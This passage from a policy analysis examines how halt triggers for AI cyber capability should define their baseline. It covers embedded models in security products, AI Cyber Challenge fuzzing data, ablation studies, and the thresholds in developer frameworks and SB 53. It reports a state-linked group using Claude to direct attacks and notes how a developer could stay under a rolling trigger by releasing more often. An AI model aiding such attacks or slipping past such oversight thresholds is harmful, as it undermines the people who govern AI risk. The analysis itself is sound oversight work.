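The companies that supply these models have started selling security products that compete with those of the vendors who buy their models. OpenAI has Codex Security, an agent that searches a customer's code for flaws, and Anthropic offers a similar service, Claude Code Security. Google runs Big Sleep and CodeMender, both described in the previous section, on its own and open-source software.

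Access to the language models also varies. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security professionals models that are more capable or refuse less. Stronger or more permissive models require more vetting, more monitoring and firmer security commitments from the customer. Small hospitals, water utilities and schools rarely have the staff to run advanced models themselves, so OpenAI also wants to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries.

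By August 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find zero-days and build exploits, to members of Daybreak Red, the upper tier of its vetted programme. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* gives OpenAI's figures for a set of higher-risk requests, such as linking exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent, and the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5 percent.

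OpenAI built that test to track how often a model agrees to help, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill. The standard model may be able to do much of what it refuses. Refusals still matter a great deal for a baseline, because a member of the public and a member of Daybreak Red could both truthfully say they use GPT-5.6, yet the member of the public gets almost no help with this kind of work.

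The same difference applies to connectors. Czarniak notes that many AI providers block or slow down automated offensive testing by default, and advises organisations to arrange authorised testing agreements. A Kali user with an ordinary account may therefore be refused when a consultancy with such an agreement is not, even though both have installed the same software. PortSwigger names its two model suppliers but not the model versions, so outsiders can't tell whether Burp's customers get a more permissive model than the public does.

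If a clause refers to "available tools" without saying who they are available to, whether a new model fires the trigger can depend on whose tools set the baseline. In the invented test set from the first section, suppose an unvetted attacker with publicly available tools solves 20 of the 100 programs, a vetted customer with a restricted model solves 50, and a new model solves 60. The trigger's margin is 25 programs. The new model fires the trigger if the baseline is the attacker's score, which it beats by 40, but not if the baseline is the vetted customer's score, which it beats by 10.

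Restrictions on access may not last long. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In a plan from the same month, OpenAI criticised limiting such systems to very few partners, without naming Anthropic, and predicted that the capability would spread anyway. On 13 May, Schneier wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. On 3 June, XBOW announced in *The Most Efficient Vulnerability Discovery Model We've Ever Tested* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was part of its platform.

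In April, one company reserved an ability for selected partners. In June, a commercial testing product contained a model with close to the same ability, according to one government evaluation. The comparison concerns finding vulnerabilities and doesn't show that the two models exploit them equally well. GPT-5.5 is generally available, but it may still refuse some customers' requests. Even so, a baseline that leaves out restricted models could need revising within weeks.

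### What attackers have used

A baseline meant to represent attackers should rest on what attackers have, and the public evidence on that is weaker than the product documentation. In its April plan, OpenAI says malicious actors already use AI for phishing, gathering information about targets, developing malware and evading detection. It adds that they don't need the most advanced models, because capable mid-tier systems already give them a meaningful advantage. The plan gives no figures, and OpenAI wrote it while arguing for wider access to its own defensive products.

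The best-known case also comes from an AI company. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to direct mostly ordinary, openly available attack tools against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. This setup resembles the connector arrangement described above more than a finished commercial platform. The report is informative because Anthropic, unlike outsiders, had access to the accounts involved, but it is not independent.

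Neither account shows that criminals or states commonly use Burp AT, XBOW or NodeZero, but both support including a general-purpose model connected to older tools in any recent estimate of what a capable attacker has. Figures about faster attacks are less useful for that estimate. Czarniak cites a Mandiant finding that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, but that average doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

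### A new model behind the same name

A name and version number are usually enough to identify conventional software, but they are no longer enough for Burp Suite, because PortSwigger upgrades its language models without updating Burp itself. PortSwigger's *AI trust and data handling* (2026) explains that the company selects a model for each task and upgrades these models after assessing them, and that users can't choose the model. Two testers could run version 2026.7 with the same settings, one in August and the other in November, and get answers from different models.

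PortSwigger also distributes Burp AT's "skills", written instructions for particular testing techniques, without requiring a Burp update. A tester can disable the skills or all AI functions, but can't keep using the AI functions with the August version of the model. Saving a copy of the installer doesn't preserve that version, because the model runs elsewhere. In an earlier FAQ, PortSwigger's *Burp AI capabilities* stated that Burp AI did not work offline.

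Results from XBOW (2025) suggest how much changing the model inside a tool can matter. In August 2025, the company replaced the models inside its agent with GPT-5 and otherwise kept the agent the same. The pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent. When the company repeated a live demonstration from the week before, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The benchmark result is more useful because live targets can change within a week, but both results come from the vendor.

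Suppose a trigger had named "XBOW" as its baseline without a date, used that benchmark, and set a margin of 25 percentage points. The change would have raised the score a new model needed to fire the trigger from 80 percent to 104 percent. The trigger could then never have fired, even though its text and the product's name had stayed the same.

Newer models also did better on another benchmark. XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5 missed 40 percent of known vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18 percent and GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent. Results from the two benchmarks can't be combined into one series, because GPT-5 passed 79 percent of the first but found only 60 percent of the vulnerabilities in the second. The second is either harder or uses a different measure of success.

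A product may also contain more than one model at a time. XBOW has described what it calls an alloy, in which the agent switches at random between models from different companies during one test. In XBOW's tests, the alloys did better than the individual models. The 55 percent that GPT-5 displaced came from an alloy of Anthropic and Google models. To describe that baseline fully, a drafter would need to specify the version of each model and the rule for switching between them. Even then, results would vary somewhat from run to run.

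XBOW at least announced these replacements. PortSwigger stores customers' prompts and the AI's answers with no fixed deletion date. Its list of the details it keeps with them includes the function used, the time and the amount of text processed, but doesn't mention the model version. A tester who wants to repeat a Burp result a year later may therefore have the whole conversation on record but not know which model produced it.

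## Separating the model's contribution from the tool's

Evaluators normally give a model hacking tools when they test its hacking ability, and vendors now build models into such tools. Both can end up with the same combination of software, which may be counted in a halt trigger's comparison either as the new model or as part of the baseline.

Suppose one such combination solves 60 of the 100 programs in the invented test set, while conventional tools solve 20. The model's developer reports a score of 60, and a vendor sells the same model inside a scanner that also scores 60. If the baseline includes the scanner, the drafter has counted the same 60 programs on both sides, so the model has no lead and the trigger can't fire. If the baseline contains only conventional tools, the model leads by 40, well over the margin of 25.

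The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that evaluators connect a model to tools such as Bash (a command line) and pwntools (a library for writing exploits) because they want to know the most it could do. Developers don't standardise these tools, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so it counts what the model and its tools can do together as the model's capability.

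Other wordings leave the question open. Amazon's threshold, which the Forum prints next to OpenAI's, counts uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and a public scanner containing a model could be one of those tools. OpenAI comes closer to ruling that out elsewhere in its framework, where it tracks a category of risk only if nobody could cause the harm with existing tools and resources "without access to frontier AI". It gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Applied to a cyber baseline, this condition would exclude every embedded frontier model. But OpenAI uses it only to choose categories, and the Critical cyber threshold doesn't repeat it.

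### The four-way test

Testers can separate the two contributions by running the same test four times, with the same operator, hardware and time limit.

| What the operator has | Programs solved |
|---|---|
| Neither tools nor model | 0 |
| Conventional tools alone | 20 |
| Model alone | 35 |
| Both | 60 |

The model adds 40 programs (60 − 20) if the operator already has the tools, and the tools add 25 (60 − 35) if the operator already has the model. These gains sum to 65, more than the 60 that the combination solves, because they count the benefit of combining the two twice. The tools and the model score a total of 55 separately, so the combination solves 5 more, and both gains include that 5.

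Averaging each contribution over both orders of addition removes the excess. If the model comes first, it adds 35 and the tools then add 25. If the tools come first, they add 20 and the model then adds 40. The averages are 37.5 for the model and 22.5 for the tools, which sum to 60. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit among partners.

A halt trigger should use the figure of 40, because attackers keep their old tools when they get a new model. The average of 37.5 gives half its weight to a history in which attackers got the model first and fuzzers afterwards. The average also depends on how testers group the tools. If they counted fuzzers and scanners as two components instead of one, they would average over six orders, and the model's share could change even though attackers had gained no new abilities.

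The trigger strictly needs only two of the four runs, tools alone and tools and model together. The Forum describes controlled trials, often called uplift studies, that compare people with AI assistance to people with existing resources such as search engines. A trial like this would produce the right figure if both groups had a full set of security tools. The other two runs are still worth doing, because a model that solves 35 programs alone is useful to attackers who never install a fuzzer, and the run with neither component shows how much of the result comes from the operator's skill.

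"Model alone" needs a definition, because a language model only produces text and other software has to act on it. All four runs therefore need the same ordinary system software, such as a compiler and a command line. The trigger also needs a stated boundary between this software and the security tools, especially because the Forum counts Bash as a hacking tool.

Testers should also record which programs each run solves, because the totals alone don't determine how many programs require the combination of tools and model. If the tools' 20 and the model's 35 don't overlap, only 5 of the 60 require the combination. If 10 programs are in both groups, the tools and the model solve 45 between them, so 15 require the combination.

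### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The largest public body of evidence on combining models with fuzzers comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database and the teams' code. Many of these researchers belonged to competing teams, including the winner, and others worked for the organisers, so they had unusually good access but were not outsiders.

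In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The scored tasks contained 63 flaws in open-source C and Java projects, most of them planted by the organisers. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. This is less than a working exploit, so the results are limited evidence of how well the systems could exploit flaws.

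Every system ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel. In six of them, a model also produced starting inputs, usually by writing a Python script that generated them. In five, a model tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw, and the system passed even failed attempts to the fuzzer. In *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that their fourth-placed system kept the failures because an input that nearly triggers a flaw is a valuable starting point for random changes. If the fuzzer then turns that input into a crash, the crash looks like the fuzzer's work alone.

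Zhang and colleagues later added a test of the tools alone. They fuzzed the same flaws without a model, using 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and pooled the results of three runs.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the scored tasks | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by fuzzing without a model | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by that fuzzing but found by at least one team | 8 | 14 | 22 |
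| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mostly to the models, because few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways, and three teams that added little except models to ordinary fuzzing still found several such flaws. This inference is reasonable given how the systems were built, but it doesn't come from an ablation, which would remove one component to see what it contributed.

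The teams found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that showed the system a recent code change and asked for flaws in it. A model can read the change and target it, which an ordinary fuzzer can't do. Models also helped when an input had to follow a complicated file format or survive decoding or decompression before it reached the flaw. An attacker who studies each new update for mistakes would therefore probably gain more from a model than the overall figures suggest.

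The comparison has errors in both directions. Zhang and colleagues helped their fuzzer by running it in laboratory conditions and only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, but it might have found more with longer runs or better starting inputs. The teams' systems also missed flaws for mundane reasons. The Wireshark project, for example, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably disabled two systems. Subtracting 34 from a team's total would therefore understate what its model added. Because every team used fuzzing, the competition did not measure what a model finds alone.

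It does give spending, so the cost per finding can be calculated. Each finding in this table is a correct, non-duplicate submission. The counts seem to include zero-days, because the 28 findings that Sheng and colleagues report for their own system include six zero-days. Across all teams, the systems found 25 different zero-days.

| Team | Total spending | Spent on models | Findings | Cost per finding |
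|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $29,400 | 43 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $21,100 | 28 | $1,410 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $11,500 | 34 | $940 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $12,200 | 28 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,900 | 28 | $2,060 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $1,100 | 41 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $600 | 1 | $7,800 |

The average cost is about $1,750 per finding. This overstates the cost of discovery because the money also paid for writing patches, which earned more points. Lacrosse's figure means little because its system broke down early.

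The 42-b3yond-6ug team found nearly as many flaws as the winner while spending less than a twentieth as much on models. Its system relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It was still one of the six systems that found at least seven flaws beyond the reach of fuzzing alone. Either a small amount of model use contributed a lot, or the team's improvements to conventional fuzzing contributed more than Zhang and colleagues think. The competition results don't show which, but they do show that spending on models is a poor measure of what the models contribute.

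In *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta breaks down by source the 118 inputs with which its system proved flaws. The system had only 43 findings because several inputs can trigger the same flaw. The ordinary fuzzer that came with each task produced 49.2 percent of the inputs, and the sample inputs that came with the tasks accounted for another 7.6 percent. Two model-driven components in the same part of the system produced 6.8 and 5.9 percent, and a third, in which a model suggested useful keywords for each function, produced none. Other parts of the system accounted for about 29 percent.

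These shares don't measure the models' full contribution, because the breakdown credits each input only to the component that finally produced it. Throughout the competition, Team Atlanta had seen discoveries by one component lead others, including the ordinary fuzzer, to later flaws. The 49.2 percent is therefore the fuzzer's share with the models' help, and nobody knows how far it would fall without them.

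*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the competition's organisers scored only what each complete system submitted, so the results can't show which technique earned them. The researchers built a common framework that runs the competition's systems outside its now-closed cloud environment. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The framework can also cap what each system spends on models. If a system still works without a model, a tester could run it once with a normal model budget and once with a budget of zero, then compare the results to estimate the model's contribution.

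### Studies that remove or replace the model

Some smaller studies do include an ablation. *ToFu* (2026) tests a fuzzer on 273 servers that give language models access to tools. The full version found between 427 and 436 bugs in three runs. Without any model, it found 293, about two thirds as many.

The model in ToFu has two jobs, choosing which checks to apply and writing starting inputs. The tool found 311 bugs when only the first job was removed and 396 when only the second was. Compared with the average full run, these are losses of about 119 and 34 bugs, or 153 in total, but removing both jobs at once reduced the count by only 137. As in the four-way test, contributions measured one at a time don't add up to the joint contribution. The gap of 16 isn't much larger than the spread between the full runs, so it may be partly chance. Starting the fuzzer with no sample inputs lowered the count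 further than removing the model did, to 244.

The model's measured contribution also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. *EchoFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The full version detected 50.4 percent more vulnerabilities than a version that used static analysis instead of the model, and 103.2 percent more than a version that made random choices. About a third of the full version's findings therefore depend on the model by the first comparison, and about half by the second.

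The baseline version of a tool should replace the language model with the best conventional method available, because that is what developers without access to a model would have used. If a tester instead deletes the model from a tool designed around it, or replaces it with random choices, the conventional baseline will look weaker than it is and the trigger will fire too easily.

The model's measured contribution also depends on the program being tested. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) includes a test on a program that measures encryption speed and takes little input. The model increased code coverage by less than 1 percent over AFL++, the conventional fuzzer, and neither fuzzer found a bug. If a test set contained mostly programs like this, almost any model would appear to add nothing.

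Switching to a weaker or different model sometimes has little effect on the results. The same study found that a compressed version of Llama 3, running locally, was competitive with GPT-4 on the network tool tcpdump. *Locus* (2025) uses a model to write conditions that help a fuzzer approach a chosen point in the code. Its gains held up with models from three companies on five vulnerabilities, except in one case where Gemini 2.0 Flash placed a condition badly and checking it took more time than it saved.

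XBOW's switch to GPT-5, by contrast, raised its pass rate sharply, possibly because XBOW's model has to plan the attack, whereas a fuzzer needs only modest help with its inputs. The evidence is thin, because the developers ran all of these tests on their own tools. But it suggests that a drafter can't assume that a tool with a weaker model is harmless, or that a stronger model will make the tool much more capable.

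### A rule for classifying components

A drafter could avoid the double counting with a rule in four parts:

1. The baseline run and the run with the new model use the same baseline tools, and differ only in the model under test.
2. A program or file belongs to the baseline if it existed on the reference date and runs without calling a language model. It doesn't matter who or what wrote it.
3. An embedded model belongs to the baseline only if the trigger names its exact version, that version existed on the reference date, and the testers hold a copy. Testers switch off every other embedded model, although the model under test may take its place.
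4. Anything the model under test has written counts as its contribution, even if it later runs without the model.

The rule applies the same way whether or not a product is classed as "AI". It treats the scanner from the start of this section as a conventional tool with its model switched off. The baseline is then 20, the model adds 40, and the trigger fires. Burp Suite can also be included in the baseline with its AI functions turned off. XBOW can't be included, because it does nothing without its models and outsiders can't store them. Excluding it lowers the baseline below what XBOW's customers can do, so the trigger fires earlier than it would if the baseline included the tools those customers actually use.

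The first hard case is a fuzzer that now runs without a model but uses a harness that a model once wrote. If the harness existed on the reference date, it belongs in the baseline under part 2, because an attacker who downloads it gets the same crashes whether a person or a model wrote it.

Authorship would be a poor test because people and models often share it. Before the competition, Team Atlanta had a model describe how certain functions behave, so that one of its fuzzers could calculate inputs that get past them. The model was often wrong and people had to correct it, but descriptions of 13 functions became a permanent part of the fuzzer. No model ran in the fuzzer during the final, and *ATLANTIS* lists it among the parts that use none. It would be very hard to work out how much of those 13 descriptions came from the model.

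An ablation can't always isolate the model's contribution. *Mut4All* (2025) uses a model to write the small programs that alter a fuzzer's test inputs. The study removes several other steps but keeps this one, because without it there would be nothing to run. A tester can still check the dates on the finished program files.

Files like these can account for much of a model's value. In *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (2026), a model designs probes that show the fuzzer when the program enters a new internal state. The fuzzer found 19 bugs in two JavaScript engines with all the probes, but 11 with a tenth of them. Testers should therefore label model-written files where they can and report the baseline with and without them. If 4 of the 20 programs in the invented baseline depend on such files, the model adds 40 programs when the baseline includes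 those 4 and 44 when it doesn't.

Part 4 prevents the opposite mistake, where a developer has a new model write a thousand harnesses, switches the model off, and attributes the resulting crashes to a conventional fuzzer alone.

The second hard case is a tool with a small model on the user's own computer, such as ai-deep-sast, which can use one to filter Semgrep's warnings. Size is a bad guide to what a model contributes, so it is a fallible basis for letting small models into the baseline automatically. A drafter may want to do so because they aren't frontier AI, and OpenAI's condition for tracking a category could be read that way. *LLMs are All You Need?* (2025) tests models on finding bugs in Mojo, a new programming language. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, found 13 bugs after extra training on specialised data, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o, without that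 training, found none. An automatic exemption would have covered the only one of these three models that found any bugs, although the result is better evidence for specialised training than for small models.

Part 3 therefore ignores model size. A local model is easier to include than a remote one, because testers can store it. The trigger has to specify any extra training or compression, since either produces a different model. If the trigger doesn't name the small model, testers switch that model off and use Semgrep's unfiltered warnings.

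That choice can decide the result. Suppose the conventional tools and the small model together solve 38 programs, and adding the new model still brings the total to 60. If the trigger names the small model as part of the baseline, the new model adds 22 and the trigger doesn't fire. If it doesn't, the new model adds 40 and the trigger fires. A drafter should run the tool with and without its small model before settling the text. A difference of one or two programs hardly matters, but if the difference is 18, whether to count the small model is a policy decision that a tester shouldn't make by changing a setting.

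## Choosing the reference point

Once a drafter can separate a tool's conventional parts from its AI parts, the parties still have to agree on a reference date and decide whether AI belongs in the baseline at all. They have four main options:

- A fixed conventional baseline contains the conventional tools of one reference date.
- A fixed baseline with AI contains all the tools of one reference date, including those with embedded models.
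- A rolling baseline contains whatever tools are available on the day of the test.
- An absolute threshold has no baseline. It names an ability or a score, and the trigger fires when a model reaches it.

### Four models in a row

Suppose four models, A to D, arrive one after another, and security vendors build each into their public products before the next arrives. The conventional tools alone solve 20 of the 100 programs in the invented test set. An operator using those tools solves 40 with model A, 60 with B, 80 with C and 95 with D. The margin is again 25.

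| Model | Programs solved | Rolling baseline | Gain over the rolling baseline | Lead over the fixed score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 95 | 80 | 15 | 75 |

The trigger fires at B when measured against the fixed score of 20, but never fires against the rolling baseline, even though attackers go from solving 20 programs to solving 95.

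A rolling baseline measures each model only against its predecessor, so the gain of model *i* is *M*ᵢ − *M*ᵢ₋₁. The four gains add up to 75, the full rise from 20 to 95. The margin limits the size of each gain but not the number of gains.

A smaller margin doesn't solve the problem. With a margin of 20 or less, the rolling trigger fires at A, and with a larger margin it never fires, so no margin makes it first fire at B or C. With a fixed baseline, the drafter can choose where the trigger first fires. A margin of 50 would make it fire at C, and a margin of 70 at D.

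The rolling result also depends on timing. B would have gained 40 over the conventional tools and fired the trigger if the developers had skipped A or if vendors had taken longer to build A into their products. If developers had released models twice as often, in steps half as large, each gain would have been about 10. A developer could therefore stay below a rolling trigger by releasing more often. Quick adoption by vendors is a realistic assumption, since XBOW put GPT-5 into its product in August 2025, the same month OpenAI released it.

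With a fixed baseline that includes AI, the result depends on the reference date.

| Reference date | Baseline | Score needed to fire | First model to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vendors adopt A | 20 | 45 | B |
| After they adopt A | 40 | 65 | C |
| After they adopt B | 60 | 85 | D |
| After they adopt C | 80 | 105 | None |

Each model generation by which the baseline date is delayed postpones the halt by one model, and with enough delay the trigger can't fire at all. If the parties negotiate for two years and then use the date of signature, they could lose much of the protection they originally wanted.

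On an unchanging test, an absolute threshold can have the same effect as a fixed conventional baseline. If the baseline is 20 programs solved and the margin is 25, the trigger fires at 45, so a drafter could just write 45 into the text. The two differ when testers replace the test set, which they have to do once models have seen the answers or can solve nearly everything. If the conventional tools solve only 5 programs in a new, harder set, the trigger with the fixed baseline fires at 30, but an absolute threshold stays at 45, so a much stronger model can pass without firing it.

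### OpenAI's dated and undated comparisons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses "net new" for harms that nobody could cause without frontier AI. It doesn't set a fixed reference date, because "e.g." precedes "available as of 2021" and the same sentence refers to what people can "currently" do. The comparison also depends on scale, cost and the type of attacker, so a harm can be new if governments could already cause it but small criminal groups could not.

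OpenAI sets a reference date in two of its High thresholds (2021 for biological and chemical weapons, 2024 for AI self-improvement) but in neither of its cyber thresholds. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

"Existing" could mean existing in April 2025, when OpenAI published the text, or on the day of the test. Suppose writing a working exploit is the bottleneck, and a public scanner with an embedded model starts to do it automatically. A later model with the same ability still reaches High if "existing" means April 2025. If it means the day of the test, the threshold works like a rolling baseline, and the later model doesn't reach High because the scanner has already removed the bottleneck.

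OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same gap. It dates the middle tier for chemical and biological risks to 2021 but gives no date for any cyber tier. The lowest cyber tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", which will grow as public tools improve. The middle cyber tier repeats the phrase about bottlenecks and adds that the help goes to small organisations, so it is at least clearer whose bottlenecks count.

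The Critical cyber threshold, which OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026, is absolute, so it needs no baseline. It can still shift, because the model has to break into "hardened" systems, and hardening improves. As more projects, like curl, check their code with AI analyzers, a model will need more skill to defeat a well-protected target. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies agree little on what counts as security best practice. An absolute threshold therefore needs a dated list of targets, for much the same reason a baseline needs a dated list of tools.

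An absolute threshold can also be set too high to give early warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, describes the Critical cyber threshold as extremely high and the High threshold as vague. It also points out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. A threshold that requires automation could miss that increase, but comparing attackers with and without the model would measure it.

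### What other developers compare with

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum quoted Amazon's comparison with "other publicly available research or tools". The comparison has no cutoff date and doesn't exclude AI, so the natural reading is a rolling baseline. "Publicly available" does exclude restricted models, such as the ones OpenAI gives only to vetted security professionals. Amazon also specifies the attacker, a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, which makes its comparison easier to test than most.

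Microsoft's wording is the clearest example of a rolling baseline. In an earlier survey of its members' policies, the Frontier Model Forum reports that Microsoft considers a model's uplift over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models belong in an estimate of what attackers can do now, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But every new open-weight release also raises the score Microsoft's next model needs before it counts as an added risk.

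Meta also uses the term "net new", and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's policy partly inspired its own criteria, but the two companies seem to mean nearly opposite things by it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary of the policy, Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI leaves frontier models out of the comparison. If a competitor's model can already break into a hospital network and a new model can too, the outcome may be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

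One of Meta's cyber outcomes also depends on what defenders can do. It covers the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". Better defensive tools make this outcome harder to reach, even if attackers remain just as capable. This makes sense for measuring harm, but it means the threshold can shift when either defenders or attackers adopt AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta may all have changed their wording since the Forum described it.

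Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, comes closest to a conventional baseline. Its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and a footnote defines "additional" as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". This baseline excludes language models of any size, so it would include Semgrep's warnings but not the small model that ai-deep-sast can use to filter them. It would also include the decision trees that fuzzlab uses to rank functions, because they don't generate anything.

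Google's footnote gives no reference date, so the baseline can still rise as conventional tools improve. Some of that improvement will come from AI. Harnesses written by models, for example, run without generative AI, so they can keep entering the baseline. This drift is probably slower than drift from embedded models, but nobody seems to have measured it.

A drafter could also copy how Google handles successive versions of a model. Google compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, rather than with the last one released. Suppose each version solves 10 more programs than the one before, and Google treats a rise of 25 as material (its policy gives no number). The third version after an assessment would qualify because it solves 30 more programs than the assessed one, whereas comparing it with the previous release would show a rise of only 10. A material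 rise leads to a new assessment only if Google believes it could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Google then tests the new version against the threshold, which still uses the baseline without generative AI.

Google uses a different comparison once a model has crossed the threshold. It may then consider what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. A model over the cyber threshold can stay in development if Google considers the security around it adequate, so crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a halt.

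Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has no cyber threshold in its main table, which covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The Forum's February report still listed a cyber entry for the company, about enhancing or automating sophisticated and destructive attacks. The current policy does contain a good example of a fixed baseline that includes AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a well-resourced team could do with the model that would otherwise require a rare specialist, and describes "otherwise" as a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

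A cyber trigger could use the same wording, but testers might struggle to recreate the conditions it describes. The leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, ran on their developers' servers, so testers without a stored copy would have to rely on old scores, which can't serve as a baseline once the test set changes.

| Policy | Comparison for cyber capability | Date | AI in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
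| OpenAI, High | Existing bottlenecks | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Critical | None, the threshold is absolute | None | Not applicable |
| Amazon | Public research and tools | None | Apparently included |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information | Day of the assessment | Open-weight models included |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources | None | Included |
| Google | Baseline without generative AI | None | Excluded |
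| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | 2023 for one biological and chemical threshold | Included in that threshold |

None of these policies sets a date for its cyber baseline, so a drafter who wants a fixed baseline can't copy a leading developer's cyber wording and would have to adapt a biology clause that sets a date.

### California's statutory exclusions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't order halts. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a frontier model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The listed cases include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition also includes two exclusions that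 work like baselines.

The first exclusion covers risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots. If a model outputs an exploit that is already in Metasploit, the resulting risk doesn't count, but it would count if the only other source were a competitor's chatbot.

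This comparison has no date either, and the text sets no condition on who wrote the public source. Once someone posts a model-written exploit on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the website is the source. The exclusion also covers only information, so it is of little use for judging a model that carries out an attack itself, which is the main concern of a halt trigger.

The second exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. The four-way test could help show whether it did. If the other software solves 58 programs alone and 60 with the model, the model's contribution looks minor, whereas a rise from 20 to 60 looks material. The statute doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as material.

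"Other software" could contain AI, so the second exclusion may let foundation models into the comparison, while the first keeps them out. If a scanner with an embedded model already solves 58 programs, a developer might argue that the model it built added almost nothing. A drafter who borrows the second exclusion for a halt trigger should specify that "other software" means conventional tools that contain no AI.

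### Risk creep and the costs of a fixed date

Alaga and Chen examine this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They are mainly concerned that, as in the example of models A to D, every model looks acceptable compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

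A "pre-AI" baseline needs a date and an explicit statement of what it excludes. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example, but GPT-4 came out in March of that year. Anthropic's 2023 baseline explicitly includes the best models of the time. Two parties could agree on "a pre-AI baseline of 2023" and still disagree about whether it includes GPT-4.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual rise "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. In the example, suppose the public tools stand at 40 after vendors adopt A, and an outside company then openly releases a model that brings attackers to 80. The rolling baseline would jump to 80 and no later model could exceed it by 25, so the release would disable the trigger just as attackers became twice as capable.

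But the Forum, whose members are the companies that any such rule would restrict, also sees drawbacks in a fixed standard. A company that keeps to one may fall behind competitors that don't, and the Forum doubts that developers can sustain this without industry-wide standards. A fixed standard also doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

A fixed baseline can become outdated when attack tools leak. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry worm used one of them a month later. A baseline dated March 2017 would leave that tool out, so a model that merely reproduced it would appear to add an ability that anyone with an internet connection already had. The parties could correct this by formally adding the leaked tool to the baseline, so the example supports a revision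 procedure more than a rolling baseline.

The competitive disadvantage of pausing is harder to dismiss, because it led Anthropic to change its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It released a substantially different version of the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says the earlier policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now thinks that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

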